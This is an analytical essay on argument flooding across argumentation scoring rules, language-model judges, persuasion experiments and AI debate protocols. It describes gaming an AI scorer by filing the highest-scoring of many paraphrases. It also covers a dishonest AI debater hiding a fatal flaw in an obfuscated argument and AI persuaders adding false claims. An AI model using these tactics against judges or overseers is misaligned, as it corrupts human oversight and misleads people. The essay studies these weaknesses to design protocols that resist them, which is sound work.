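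Fake accounts can also vote down a strong objection. The resistance principle addresses this danger but gives little protection. If 18 of 20 honest voters approve an objection and 200 fake accounts then vote against it, its score falls from 0.9 to 0.082 under the proportional functions and from 0.88 to 0.11 under the function of Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues. The minimum score therefore preserves almost none of a good argument's strength under heavy attack, yet it makes every worthless argument strong enough to use in a flood. Checking that each account belongs to a real person would protect better against both tactics, although real people can still coordinate their votes.

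### Language models as writers and judges

A language model can rate arguments much faster than voters can. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system, ArgLLMs, in which the model also writes the arguments. It works in three steps:

1. The model writes one short argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes one argument for and one against each of these.
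2. The same model rates each argument from 0% to 100%, considering both its truth and how well it supports or refutes its target.
3. DF-QuAD combines the ratings, and the system calls the claim true if its final strength exceeds 0.5.

The claim itself starts either at 0.5 or at a score the model estimates. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model rated the supporting argument at 0.85 and the attacking one at 0.70, although the attacking argument's first point was a lack of precise historical records.

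Freedman and colleagues tested the system on three sets of 500 claims, covering common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical problems. It was about as accurate as asking the model to reason step by step. With the system, for example, GPT-4o mini correctly judged up to 81% of the claims about misconceptions, compared with 79% with step-by-step reasoning. On the medical claims, the larger GPT-4o reached at most 83% with the system, compared with 85% when it answered directly.

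Adding arguments made little difference to accuracy. Averaged over the 22 reported combinations of model and dataset, the deeper version, which has six arguments instead of two, was about 1 percentage point more accurate when the claim started at 0.5 and slightly less accurate when the model estimated the claim's starting score. Letting the model estimate that score raised accuracy by almost 6 points in the shallow version, so the estimate mattered more than the four extra arguments. But every argument had at most one supporter and one attacker, so the experiment did not test what happens when one side has many more arguments.

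The system is meant to let users contest its verdicts by adding arguments or changing base scores. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, such changes never move the claim's strength in the wrong direction. This guarantee helps a flooder as much as an honest user.

Later systems changed who writes or rates the arguments. *MArgE* (2025) merges argument trees from several language models and has a separate model rate the arguments. In *ART* (2026), a judge model compares a supporting argument with an attacking one and decides which is stronger, or declares a tie. A separate judge is essential in a real contest because a debater who rated her own arguments could give them all the maximum score of 1.

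In *ARGORA*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) used three copies of a model as experts that proposed answers, criticised one another's reasons and replied to the criticism. With GPT-4o mini and DF-QuAD, the system was more accurate than the best of four simpler methods on four of seven benchmarks, equally accurate on one and slightly less accurate on two. More rounds of discussion helped only slightly.

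Jin and colleagues also ran into something close to argument flooding, though none of the experts was trying to win by volume. In early versions, the experts produced many nearly identical arguments, which pushed final strengths towards 0 or 1. The system now measures how similar the texts are and drops arguments that overlap too much.

### Weak or worthless?

To stop a flood, a scorer has to rate worthless arguments very close to 0. Jin and colleagues observed two problems with how language models do this. The models tended to give exactly 0 or 1 even when the quality of the argument didn't justify it, and they often gave scores between 0.8 and 1 regardless of quality. The researchers observed this while building their system, and they give no figures for it in their account of the scoring method.

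Their remedy was to forbid scores of exactly 0 and 1, tell the model to give an adequate argument 0.5, and expect most scores to fall between 0.3 and 0.7. This may well make the scores more informative in a cooperative discussion, but in a contest the narrower range makes flooding easier. If the worst arguments get 0.3 and the best get 0.7, three of the worst outweigh one of the best under the h-categoriser, and four do so under DF-QuAD. The ArgLLMs prompt has a similar weakness, since it encourages moderate ratings whenever the model is unsure.

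ARGORA's score is also an average of three ratings, for relevance, evidence and logic. An argument that is relevant and coherent but offers no evidence might get 0.5 for relevance, 0.05 for evidence and 0.5 for logic, which average to 0.35. Using the lowest of the three ratings would give it 0.05.

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) compared asking the model for a rating with three more complicated methods, which generate several answers and measure how well they agree. Asking directly gave the most accurate verdicts in 25 of 36 configurations and was never significantly worse than the best method. They ran each configuration only once, with fairly small models.

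A flooder could exploit the more complicated methods too. Their raw results do not fit the scale from 0 to 1, so Zhou and colleagues sorted them into twenty groups by rank and spread the groups evenly over the scale. If a judge did this with a pool of only worthless arguments, the scores would still average about 0.5.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In its system, the model Qwen3-8B writes as many arguments as it considers correct, and the verdict can be true, false or uncertain. The paper compares fixed scores of 0.5, scores the model gives when asked, and scores from a model trained for the task. Training adjusted the latter model's argument scores until DF-QuAD gave claims the right verdicts. Some versions also learned to score paraphrases alike and rank arguments by quality.

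The tests used 750 claims divided almost equally among the three verdicts, and another 1,746 real-world claims from a fact-checking dataset. For the second set, the table averages the accuracies for the three verdicts. The last two columns show how much scores varied between paraphrases and how closely the scores matched an expected ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the scores | Accuracy, 750 claims | Accuracy, real-world claims | Variance between paraphrases | Match with ranking |
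|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 | – | – |
| Asking the model | 0.585 | 0.406 | 0.013 | 0.878 |
| Training on verdicts | 0.677 | 0.460 | 0.008 | 0.709 |
| Training on verdicts, paraphrases and rankings | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.006 | 0.921 |
| Direct answer without arguments | 0.635 | 0.454 | – | – |

Asking the model for scores was hardly better than giving every argument 0.5. With fixed scores, the verdict depends only on how many arguments each side has, yet that verdict was right for 55.5% of the balanced claims, compared with about a third for guessing. As in the debate about YouTubers, the number of arguments was informative because nobody had chosen it in order to win.

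The ranking results look more encouraging, but they don't show whether the scorer recognises worthless arguments. GPT-5 wrote four arguments of decreasing quality for each test, and the researchers kept a set only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice put them in the same order, which removed the difficult cases. A scorer can also rank four arguments perfectly while rating them 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, in which case a flood of the worst ones would severely distort the cumulative score.

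Training on verdicts improved accuracy but made the ranking worse. Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in the artificial data may be partly responsible. Another likely reason is that this training lowers the scores of all arguments against a true claim, even sensible ones, so the scorer may learn which side is right instead of which arguments are good.

### Inflating a score through wording

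Paraphrases of the same argument receive different scores, so a debater may be able to raise her scores without improving her arguments. A variance of 0.013 means that scores typically differ from their average by about 0.11. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best of ten paraphrases scores about 0.18 above the average. A debater who can consult the scorer, or a similar model, could then write ten versions of each weak argument and file only the highest-scoring one. That would raise a typical score from 0.05 to more than 0.2.

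This estimate assumes that scores vary as much near the bottom of the scale as elsewhere, which may be wrong. But the experiment used ordinary paraphrases, and text written to impress the scorer, with confident language or invented statistics, might gain more.

Raising the starting score from 0.05 to 0.2 has a large effect under every rule that counts attackers. The next table shows how many weak attackers it takes to do at least as much damage as one attacker of strength 0.9. The third rule in the table is the adjustable one from Doder and colleagues, with its exchange rate set to 2.

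| Rule | Weak attackers at 0.05 | Weak attackers at 0.2 | Weak attackers at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-categoriser, quadratic energy, Euler-based | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| DF-QuAD | 45 | 11 | 4 |
| Adjustable rule, α = 2 | 324 | 21 | 4 |
| Max-based | no number is enough | no number is enough | no number is enough |

A hundred attackers rated 0.2 reduce the claim's score to 0.024 under the h-categoriser, compared with 0.083 at their original rating. They also exceed a threshold of 0.1, and the five strongest together outweigh the good objection.

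In the 2026 system, a flooder could also aim for an uncertain verdict. The system calls a claim true only if DF-QuAD scores it at two thirds or more. Once the attack total exceeds two thirds, no amount of support can bring the claim up to that threshold. Twenty-two attackers at 0.05 each are enough, as are five at 0.2. The system has no opponent who could add them, but an open debate with the same rules would.

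### Scoring an argument at zero

The obvious remedy is to give worthless arguments a starting score of exactly 0, but neither ARGORA nor the vote function of Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues allows this. Even where 0 is allowed, rating errors let some filler through, as they do with a threshold. If the judge rates five of a hundred worthless attackers at 0.2 and the rest at 0, the claim still falls to 0.25. With a thousand attackers and the same error rate, it falls to 0.045.

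The opposite mistake is to score a good argument too low. If the judge gives 0 to the objection that deserved 0.9, the claim stays at 0.5 instead of falling to 0.263. Such mistakes are unlikely to be random. Votes measure popularity, so a technical objection that only one voter in twenty understands gets 0.05, the same score as filler. A language model that rates arguments for truth may give a correct point a low score because it contradicts what the model learned in training or relies on evidence that is too recent.

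An argument silenced with a starting score of 0 stays at 0 under the h-categoriser and the Euler-based semantics. Under DF-QuAD, supporting arguments can raise its score, so a debater can appeal by supplying better evidence. Filler arguments cannot raise each other's scores if the judge gives them all 0, but if some of them score above 0, those can raise the rest.

A judge could also give a starting score of 0 only to arguments with defects that others can check, such as an invented source or a point about a different question. This protects unpopular arguments better than a general judgement of quality does, but vague, harmless-looking filler still adds to the sum.

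Whoever sets the starting scores can also abuse them. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* describes a search for changes to base scores that produce a desired ranking of claims, and the search often succeeded on small layered graphs. It is meant to show people how they could get a different decision, for example on a loan application, but a dishonest judge could use it to find the least noticeable way to change the winner. In the standard flood, lowering each attacker's starting score from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the claim's strength from 0.083 to 0.333, and few readers could say which of the two starting scores was fair.

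## How human and AI judges respond to the number of arguments

Debaters can plan a flood against a scoring rule because they know its formula. Most judges form an impression of the whole debate without using a formula, and only experiments can show how extra arguments change that impression. Suppose a debater adds a weak argument to a good one. A judge who adds up the arguments' strengths moves further towards her, one who averages them moves back, and one who goes by the best argument doesn't move. Experiments have found reactions resembling all three, depending partly on how much attention people pay.

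### Attention and dilution

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo ran the best-known tests, in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). In one, students read three strong arguments for a proposal, three weak ones, or all six. Students with nothing at stake agreed most after reading all six. Among students whom the proposal would affect, adding the weak arguments to the strong ones did not increase agreement. In the other test, 168 students read three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak. The number of arguments mattered more to students with nothing at stake, and quality mattered more to the rest.

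Petty and Cacioppo explain this with the elaboration likelihood model. In this model, people who care about an issue examine the arguments, while people who do not care use shortcuts, such as taking a long list for a strong case. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) turns such theories into instructions for AI persuaders. It draws the lesson that experts need substantive arguments, while disengaged audiences respond to the number of arguments.

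The involved students' responses are hard to match to a single rule. If three strong arguments each have a strength of 0.8 and three weak ones each have 0.2, adding the weak ones raises the sum from 2.4 to 3 and lowers the average from 0.8 to 0.5, while the maximum stays at 0.8. Finding no gain fits the maximum best, but a small experiment could easily miss a slight rise or fall.

Other experiments have found that adding a weaker item clearly lowers what people will pay for the whole. In *The Presenter's Paradox* (2012), Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz asked people what they would pay for a music player with a case, and they offered about $240 on average. People who saw the same package with a free song download offered only about $180. Yet most people choosing a package to present to buyers included the song. They expected buyers to add up the items' values, but the buyers seem to have averaged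 them.

Sivanathan and Kakkar found the same effect with arguments in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (2017). People who heard a drug's serious side effects together with its minor ones judged the drug less dangerous than people who heard only the serious ones. Debaters can apparently dilute strong arguments with weak ones when the judge is a person, just as they can when an averaging rule scores the debate.

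Krüger, Mata and Ihmels argue in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited* (2014) that the paradox arises because buyers see one package alone while presenters compare several. Someone who sees both packages side by side can tell that the song is a bonus. A debate judge compares two sides, but she never sees the same case with and without its filler, so she is like the buyer in this respect.

All these experiments used lists short enough for a reader to consider each item, such as nine arguments or a dozen side effects. With a hundred arguments, even an involved reader might use shortcuts, because examining them all would take too long.

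### Claims in conversations with AI

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments on how AI systems persuade people. In these experiments, 19 language models argued for political positions in conversations with British adults. The experiments involved 76,977 people and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

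The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, or presenting facts and evidence. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points when they told the model only to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more of these claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.76, but its strength is very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99).

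The study randomly assigned strategies to models but did not set the number of claims, which depended on the strategy. An instruction to use evidence also changes the kind of argument a model makes, so any link between the number of claims and the judges' responses may reflect other differences between the arguments.

Another result suggests that the number of claims explains only part of the effect. In a second procedure, open-source models wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a model trained on earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This made them 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain.

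More claims also meant more false ones. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to over 25, and the share that a fact-checking model rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. It therefore made more true claims, but also roughly four times as many false ones. Falsehood itself did not seem to persuade people, since another model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to fabricate information, though its accuracy fell slightly.

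Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to testing quantity directly. In four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, they compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. The researchers then restricted the AI to replies about as short and slow as the debaters' own, and coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

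| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Points compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | −4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | 0 |

The debaters' claim counts in the table are estimates derived from the reported effect of coaching, which added about 1.6 claims, or 54%.

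Restricting the AI cut the number of claims it made by two thirds and removed its advantage over the coached debaters. But the restriction also changed the length and speed of its replies, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long, instant replies may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. People also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Both ratings fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood.

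Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. The fit is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims brings the same gain, and each additional claim adds less than the one before, as each additional attacker does under the h-categoriser. The unrestricted AI made 25 more claims than the restricted one and gained 4.2 points, a gain of 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.30 in the 2025 experiments.

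The restricted AI and the coached debaters don't fit this pattern well. The AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters, and its conversations had more turns, but it was no more persuasive. Something about the debaters' arguments evidently made up for their smaller number.

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims might persuade better, which closely match different scoring rules. Each claim may add a little persuasion, as in a sum. People may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, as in the card-based rule. Or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener.

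Under this last explanation, listeners go by the best argument, but adding arguments still helps. Suppose each claim has a 3% chance of winning a listener over. If the chances are independent, 12 claims succeed with 31% of listeners and 37 claims with 68%. The same tactic can work against the max-based rule when a judge's ratings vary unpredictably. The data cannot distinguish the three explanations, although they imply very different outcomes for a hundred poor arguments.

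The listeners were also bad at recognising false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These listeners could not have given false claims the low base scores that protect a scoring rule from a flood of them.

When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less for a debate judge, who usually gives her verdict immediately.

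### Readers who stop early

In these conversations, the persuader largely decides how much the other person reads, but readers on a debate platform decide for themselves, and few read everything. *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates* (Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues, 2024) simulated such readers on 2,959 debates from Kialo, where users attach arguments for and against a claim and vote on them. It tested seven reading orders under DF-QuAD, the Euler-based semantics and quadratic energy. For each order, it compared the scores based on the arguments read so far with the scores based on the whole debate.

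The best reading order covered the direct replies to the main claim before going deeper, alternating between the highest-rated remaining argument for and the highest-rated one against. It produced the correct ranking of the claim and its direct replies after 17% to 50% of the debate had been read, depending on the scoring rule. Chronological order did much worse. Early arguments tended to support the main claim, probably because the person who starts a debate often posts arguments for their own side first. Under DF-QuAD, the first arguments read chronologically made the scores less accurate. A flooder who posts early would have the same advantage with readers who start at the beginning.

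Alternating between the sides also limits the effect of a one-sided flood. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has ten supporters of strength 0.1 and a hundred attackers of strength 0.05. Under quadratic energy, the claim's final strength is 0.03 when all the arguments are counted. Somebody who reads twenty arguments in alternating order sees ten from each side and would score the claim at 0.6. A random selection of twenty would typically contain eighteen attackers and two supporters, which gives a score of about 0.34.

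Thieyre and colleagues treat the score of the whole debate as correct, so by their measure the alternating reader makes the largest error here. That standard is reasonable for Kialo, where moderators remove duplicates and merge overlapping points. Only about one claim in 10,000 there has more than 23 direct replies. But in a flooded debate, a reader who stops early may well be closer to the truth than one who reads everything.

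The votes are of little help because at least half of the claims on Kialo have none. The simulation gives each of these claims a base score of 0.5, ten times that of an argument in the standard flood.

### AI judges, length and repetition

Research on AI judges has mostly measured how they respond to length. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, came close to testing a flood of paraphrases. They took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had a model rephrase the items, and put the rephrased items before the originals, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the longer answers in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did in 9%.

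*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much a debater might gain from wordiness alone. A judge model compared one model's answers with a fixed set of answers. The answering model won about 23% of the comparisons when told to be brief and about 64% when told to be wordy. A statistical correction for length narrowed this range to between 42% and 52%.

Both tests used judges that are now several generations old, and GPT-4's result suggests that more capable models are less affected by simple padding. The correction for length works for a ranking based on hundreds of answers, where the effect of length can be estimated, but it is less useful in a single debate, where one case may be longer for a good reason. Neither test separates the number of points from the number of words, so a judge that prefers longer answers might favor ten short arguments over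 one long one, or the reverse.

AI judges also respond to how many other judges agree with them. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. The researchers instructed some copies to start from a true view of the topic and the others from a false one. A judge that was alone in its opinion after the debate changed its answer during the discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

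Agreement between two copies of one model is weak evidence, because the copies are hardly independent sources. Yet in panels of copies, a lone dissenting judge gave way more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In panels of different models, the lone judge gave way more often when it was wrong, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, likewise found that pressure from the majority kept AI agents from correcting mistakes in logic puzzles. These studies concern the number of speakers, so they are only indirect evidence of how a judge would treat many similar arguments from one speaker.

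Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, study AI legal judges and include the number of arguments among the features they examine. Their 15 cases come from appeal courts whose own judges disagreed, and advocate models of varying ability argue both sides. Suttle and Lillis want a judge that is open to persuasion but does not simply follow the better advocate. Because such cases have no agreed answer to compare a verdict with, they can show whether the number of arguments sways a judge, but not whether it misleads the judge.

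### Debates with equal limits

Unlike the persuasion experiments, experiments on debate include an opponent who can object to a bad claim. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about short stories they had not read. In a debate, two people who knew the story defended different answers. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for an answer that was right half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

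The amount of text cannot explain this result. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including 250 of quotation, and the single adviser could write twice as much, so the limit per round was the same. The debates were also shorter overall, at 68% of the length of the consultancies, and the extra text in the consultancies did not make up for the lack of an opponent.

Judges could ask for another round whenever they liked, but each one lowered their score by a small penalty of 0.05 points. With the scoring formula that Michael and colleagues used, a judge who is rightly 90% sure should ask for another round if she expects to be 92% sure afterwards. Even so, a third of the mistakes in debates came from judges who stopped too early, before the debaters could answer the judge's final reasoning. In consultancies, 52% of the mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.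 A flood of arguments could make both problems worse by burying evidence and giving a tired judge a reason to stop.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar benefit with AI debaters and claims about COVID-19. Human judges were right after 70% of 448 debates and 60% of 448 consultancies. The opponent mainly stopped judges from abandoning correct answers. Depending on their initial confidence, 12% to 20% of judges who started with the right answer gave it up after a debate, compared with 27% to 41% after a consultancy.

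AI judges benefit less reliably from debate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read debates, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-source model, fell from 72% to 48%. Both sides had the same word limit and number of turns, so a difference in volume cannot explain Gemma's decline. Because a weak judge can become less accurate even without flooding, a test of flooding would need a baseline debate with equal limits for both sides.

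The judge's instructions also matter. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) judged policy debates between AI systems partly on whether a debater had left arguments unanswered. A judge who follows that criterion gives debaters an incentive to make more arguments than their opponents can answer, as in spreading, regardless of how the number of arguments would otherwise affect her.

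All these debates gave both sides equal space. None tested what happens when one debater makes ten or a hundred times as many arguments as the other, or compared many short arguments with a few long ones under the same word limit.

### Which scoring rules resemble real judges

The experiments fit different rules in different conditions.

| Rule | Effect of adding weak arguments to a good one | Closest experimental result |
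|---|---|---|
| h-categoriser and other sums | a stronger case, usually with smaller gains as the number grows | more claims went with more persuasion in conversations with AI |
| Card-based | a much stronger case, almost whatever their quality | students with nothing at stake preferred longer lists |
| Average | a weaker case | a free song lowered the price, and minor side effects made a drug seem safer |
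| Max-based | no change | weak arguments brought no gain with involved students |
| Dung's procedure | another chance that one goes unanswered | no direct test, but some judging criteria penalise unanswered points |

The matches are loose because people in these experiments rated products, drugs or political opinions, and nobody asked them to assign a strength to each argument. The same person may also switch between patterns. For example, an involved judge might rely on the best argument in a list of five but be impressed by the length of a list of fifty.

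A rule can predict judges' verdicts accurately and still be a poor way to judge. If disengaged readers count arguments, a rule that counts arguments may predict their verdicts, but it will also reproduce their mistakes.

A fairly simple experiment could measure the judges' own break-even count, which is the number of weak arguments that moves them as much as one strong argument. One group of judges would rate arguments individually. Other judges would then see debates in which a claim faces either one argument rated 0.9 or a growing number of arguments rated 0.05 each. The total number of words would stay the same, so that length could not explain the result. Some debates would include replies and others would not.

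That count would place the judges on the adjustable scale of Doder and colleagues, where α is 1 for the h-categoriser and grows without limit towards the max-based rule. α would be about 1.4 if 60 weak arguments matched the strong one, and about 0.56 if five did. If adding weak arguments made judges less convinced, no value of α would fit, and an average would describe them better. But the estimate would depend heavily on the ratings. If the first group had rated the weak arguments at 0.1 instead of 0.05, the same count of 60 would give an α of about 1.9.

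## Debate rules that limit what a flood can achieve

Every argument a judge reads can affect the result, whether she applies a formula or forms an overall impression. Some proposals for debate between AI systems avoid this by having the debaters narrow their dispute to one small point. The judge decides only that point, and whoever wins it wins the debate. A flooder can still submit a hundred arguments, but the judge examines only one of them. Whether this stops the flooder depends on how the rules connect that one argument to the rest.

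### A single line of dispute

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters advise the judge on where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater brings up the beaches or the weather. The debate ends when one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind again.

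Counting prime numbers shows why a single line of argument can be enough. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. If Bob disputes her total, she must split it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob disputes a wrong one. After about 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

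Volume doesn't help Alice here, because her total depends on every part of the range. With a billion numbers, Bob would need only ten more rounds to expose a false total. Likewise, in a mathematical proof with thousands of pages, Bob names the first faulty step and they debate only that step, so a dishonest debater who adds steps only creates more places where the proof can be wrong.

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image, and with random pixels it recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if not. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, so the dishonest one had to mislead the judge with true evidence. But each side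 revealed three pixels, so the test doesn't show what happens when one side can reveal more.

The objections in a flood are independent of each other, unlike the steps of a proof. Suppose an opponent of closing the high street files a hundred objections, each a separate reason to vote no. If a supporter refutes one, the other 99 are unaffected.

In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, the supporter can win by pointing out a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many she gave. This reverses the incentive behind spreading, because each extra objection gives the supporter another target. They admit that judges may find the rule unintuitive. A judge might still believe an emotionally convincing point after learning that another point from the same debater was misleading.

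The rule is also too harsh on honest debaters. If a debater has twenty independent clues and each has a 2% chance of being mistaken, she has a 33% chance of including at least one mistake. For arguments that combine weak evidence, Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated, though they say this needs testing. This exception makes flooding possible again, because a debater who files a hundred points and correctly labels each one as barely relevant has overstated nothing.

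They also propose that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They write that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. In the standard flood, the debater would claim a total strength of 5 for her hundred objections, then give totals for smaller and smaller groups. After seven halvings, the judge would have to rate only one objection. This exposes a flooder who has inflated her ratings, as long as her opponent can tell which ratings are inflated. But if each objection really is worth 0.05, the total is correct and the flood succeeds.

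### Flaws that neither side can find

Following a single path works only if Bob knows where the mistake is. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments from 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. In free discussion, dishonest debaters dodged questions and kept repeating their most compelling points. The researchers then introduced rounds in which each debater supports a position with two to four claims, both raise objections, and the debate continues on one disputed objection. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

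A more serious problem remained, which Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime but is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. Her opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't reliably say which unless he can factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is so hard. They found the arguments about physics much harder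 to tell from honest ones.

A method from formal logic shows how such arguments grow. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. She then splits each of them in the same way, using new statements whose truth is equally uncertain. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false, so a judge who checks a random step has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Bob does no better by choosing which statement to follow at each split, because he has to guess which one is false.

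A rule under which one flaw loses the debate deters a flood of false points, because the opponent can easily find a weak one. Without the rule, refuting that point would leave almost all of the flood's strength. The rule does little against an obfuscated argument, which can be just as long, because the opponent can't find the flaw, even though exposing it would defeat the whole argument.

Honest arguments can look just like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out one honest argument, and about 30 steps covered less than half of it. A dishonest critic can claim that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and the judge can't easily tell whether the critic is right. This is partly because the debaters may have reached their answer by a much shorter route. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short in a form that an AI system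 can judge, yet far too long to write out in a form that a person can judge.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust only arguments in which random checks would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. Such an argument must be either small or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. The later protocols define this robustness precisely.

### Estimating what nobody knows

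Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then has to pick one of his estimates, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that in the next round. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't locate it herself, she can't show that his estimates are wrong.

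The method requires a stable argument, which is one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its sub-claims change slightly. The 1,024-step argument is very unstable. If Bob lowers his estimate for every step from 100% to 99.9% and treats the steps as independent, the probability that all of them hold falls from 100% to about 36%. An honest proof of the same length is just as unstable, so the guarantee doesn't cover it either.

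### Checking sub-claims at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace the estimates with random checks. Their protocol covers the same class of stable arguments and works as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, divides the question into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her list must lead to her answer under an aggregation rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote.
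2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the list. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to that sub-claim in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her about it, and loses otherwise.

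In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption in a research paper. The judge would accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it, so each paper has its own sub-claim. Alice lists two thirds of the papers as meeting both conditions. If the assumption lacks a majority, at most half of the papers meet them, so at least a sixth of all the papers are false entries on her list. Bob picks a paper at random from her list. His chance of hitting a false entry is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4.

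In general, if Alice says that a share f of the sub-claims supports a false conclusion, one random check exposes a lie with a probability of at least:

(f − 1/2) / f

The number of sub-claims doesn't appear in this formula. With 99 papers, Alice would list 66 as passing, and at least 17 of these would have to be false, which gives Bob a 26% chance. With 9,999 papers, his chance is still 25%. A liar therefore gains almost nothing by making the list longer.

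But her margin matters a lot. If she says that 50 of the 99 papers pass, one false entry is enough to overturn the majority, and each random check has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Bob would need 149 random checks for a 95% chance, so he would do better to check all 50. Under the protocol, he can skip this work by objecting that the conclusion is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

| Share Alice says is true | Chance that one check exposes a lie | Sensitivity | Checks for a 95% chance |
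|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1/2 | 2 | 5 |
| 90% | 4/9 | 2.25 | 6 |
| Two thirds | 1/4 | 4 | 11 |
| 60% | 1/6 | 6 | 17 |
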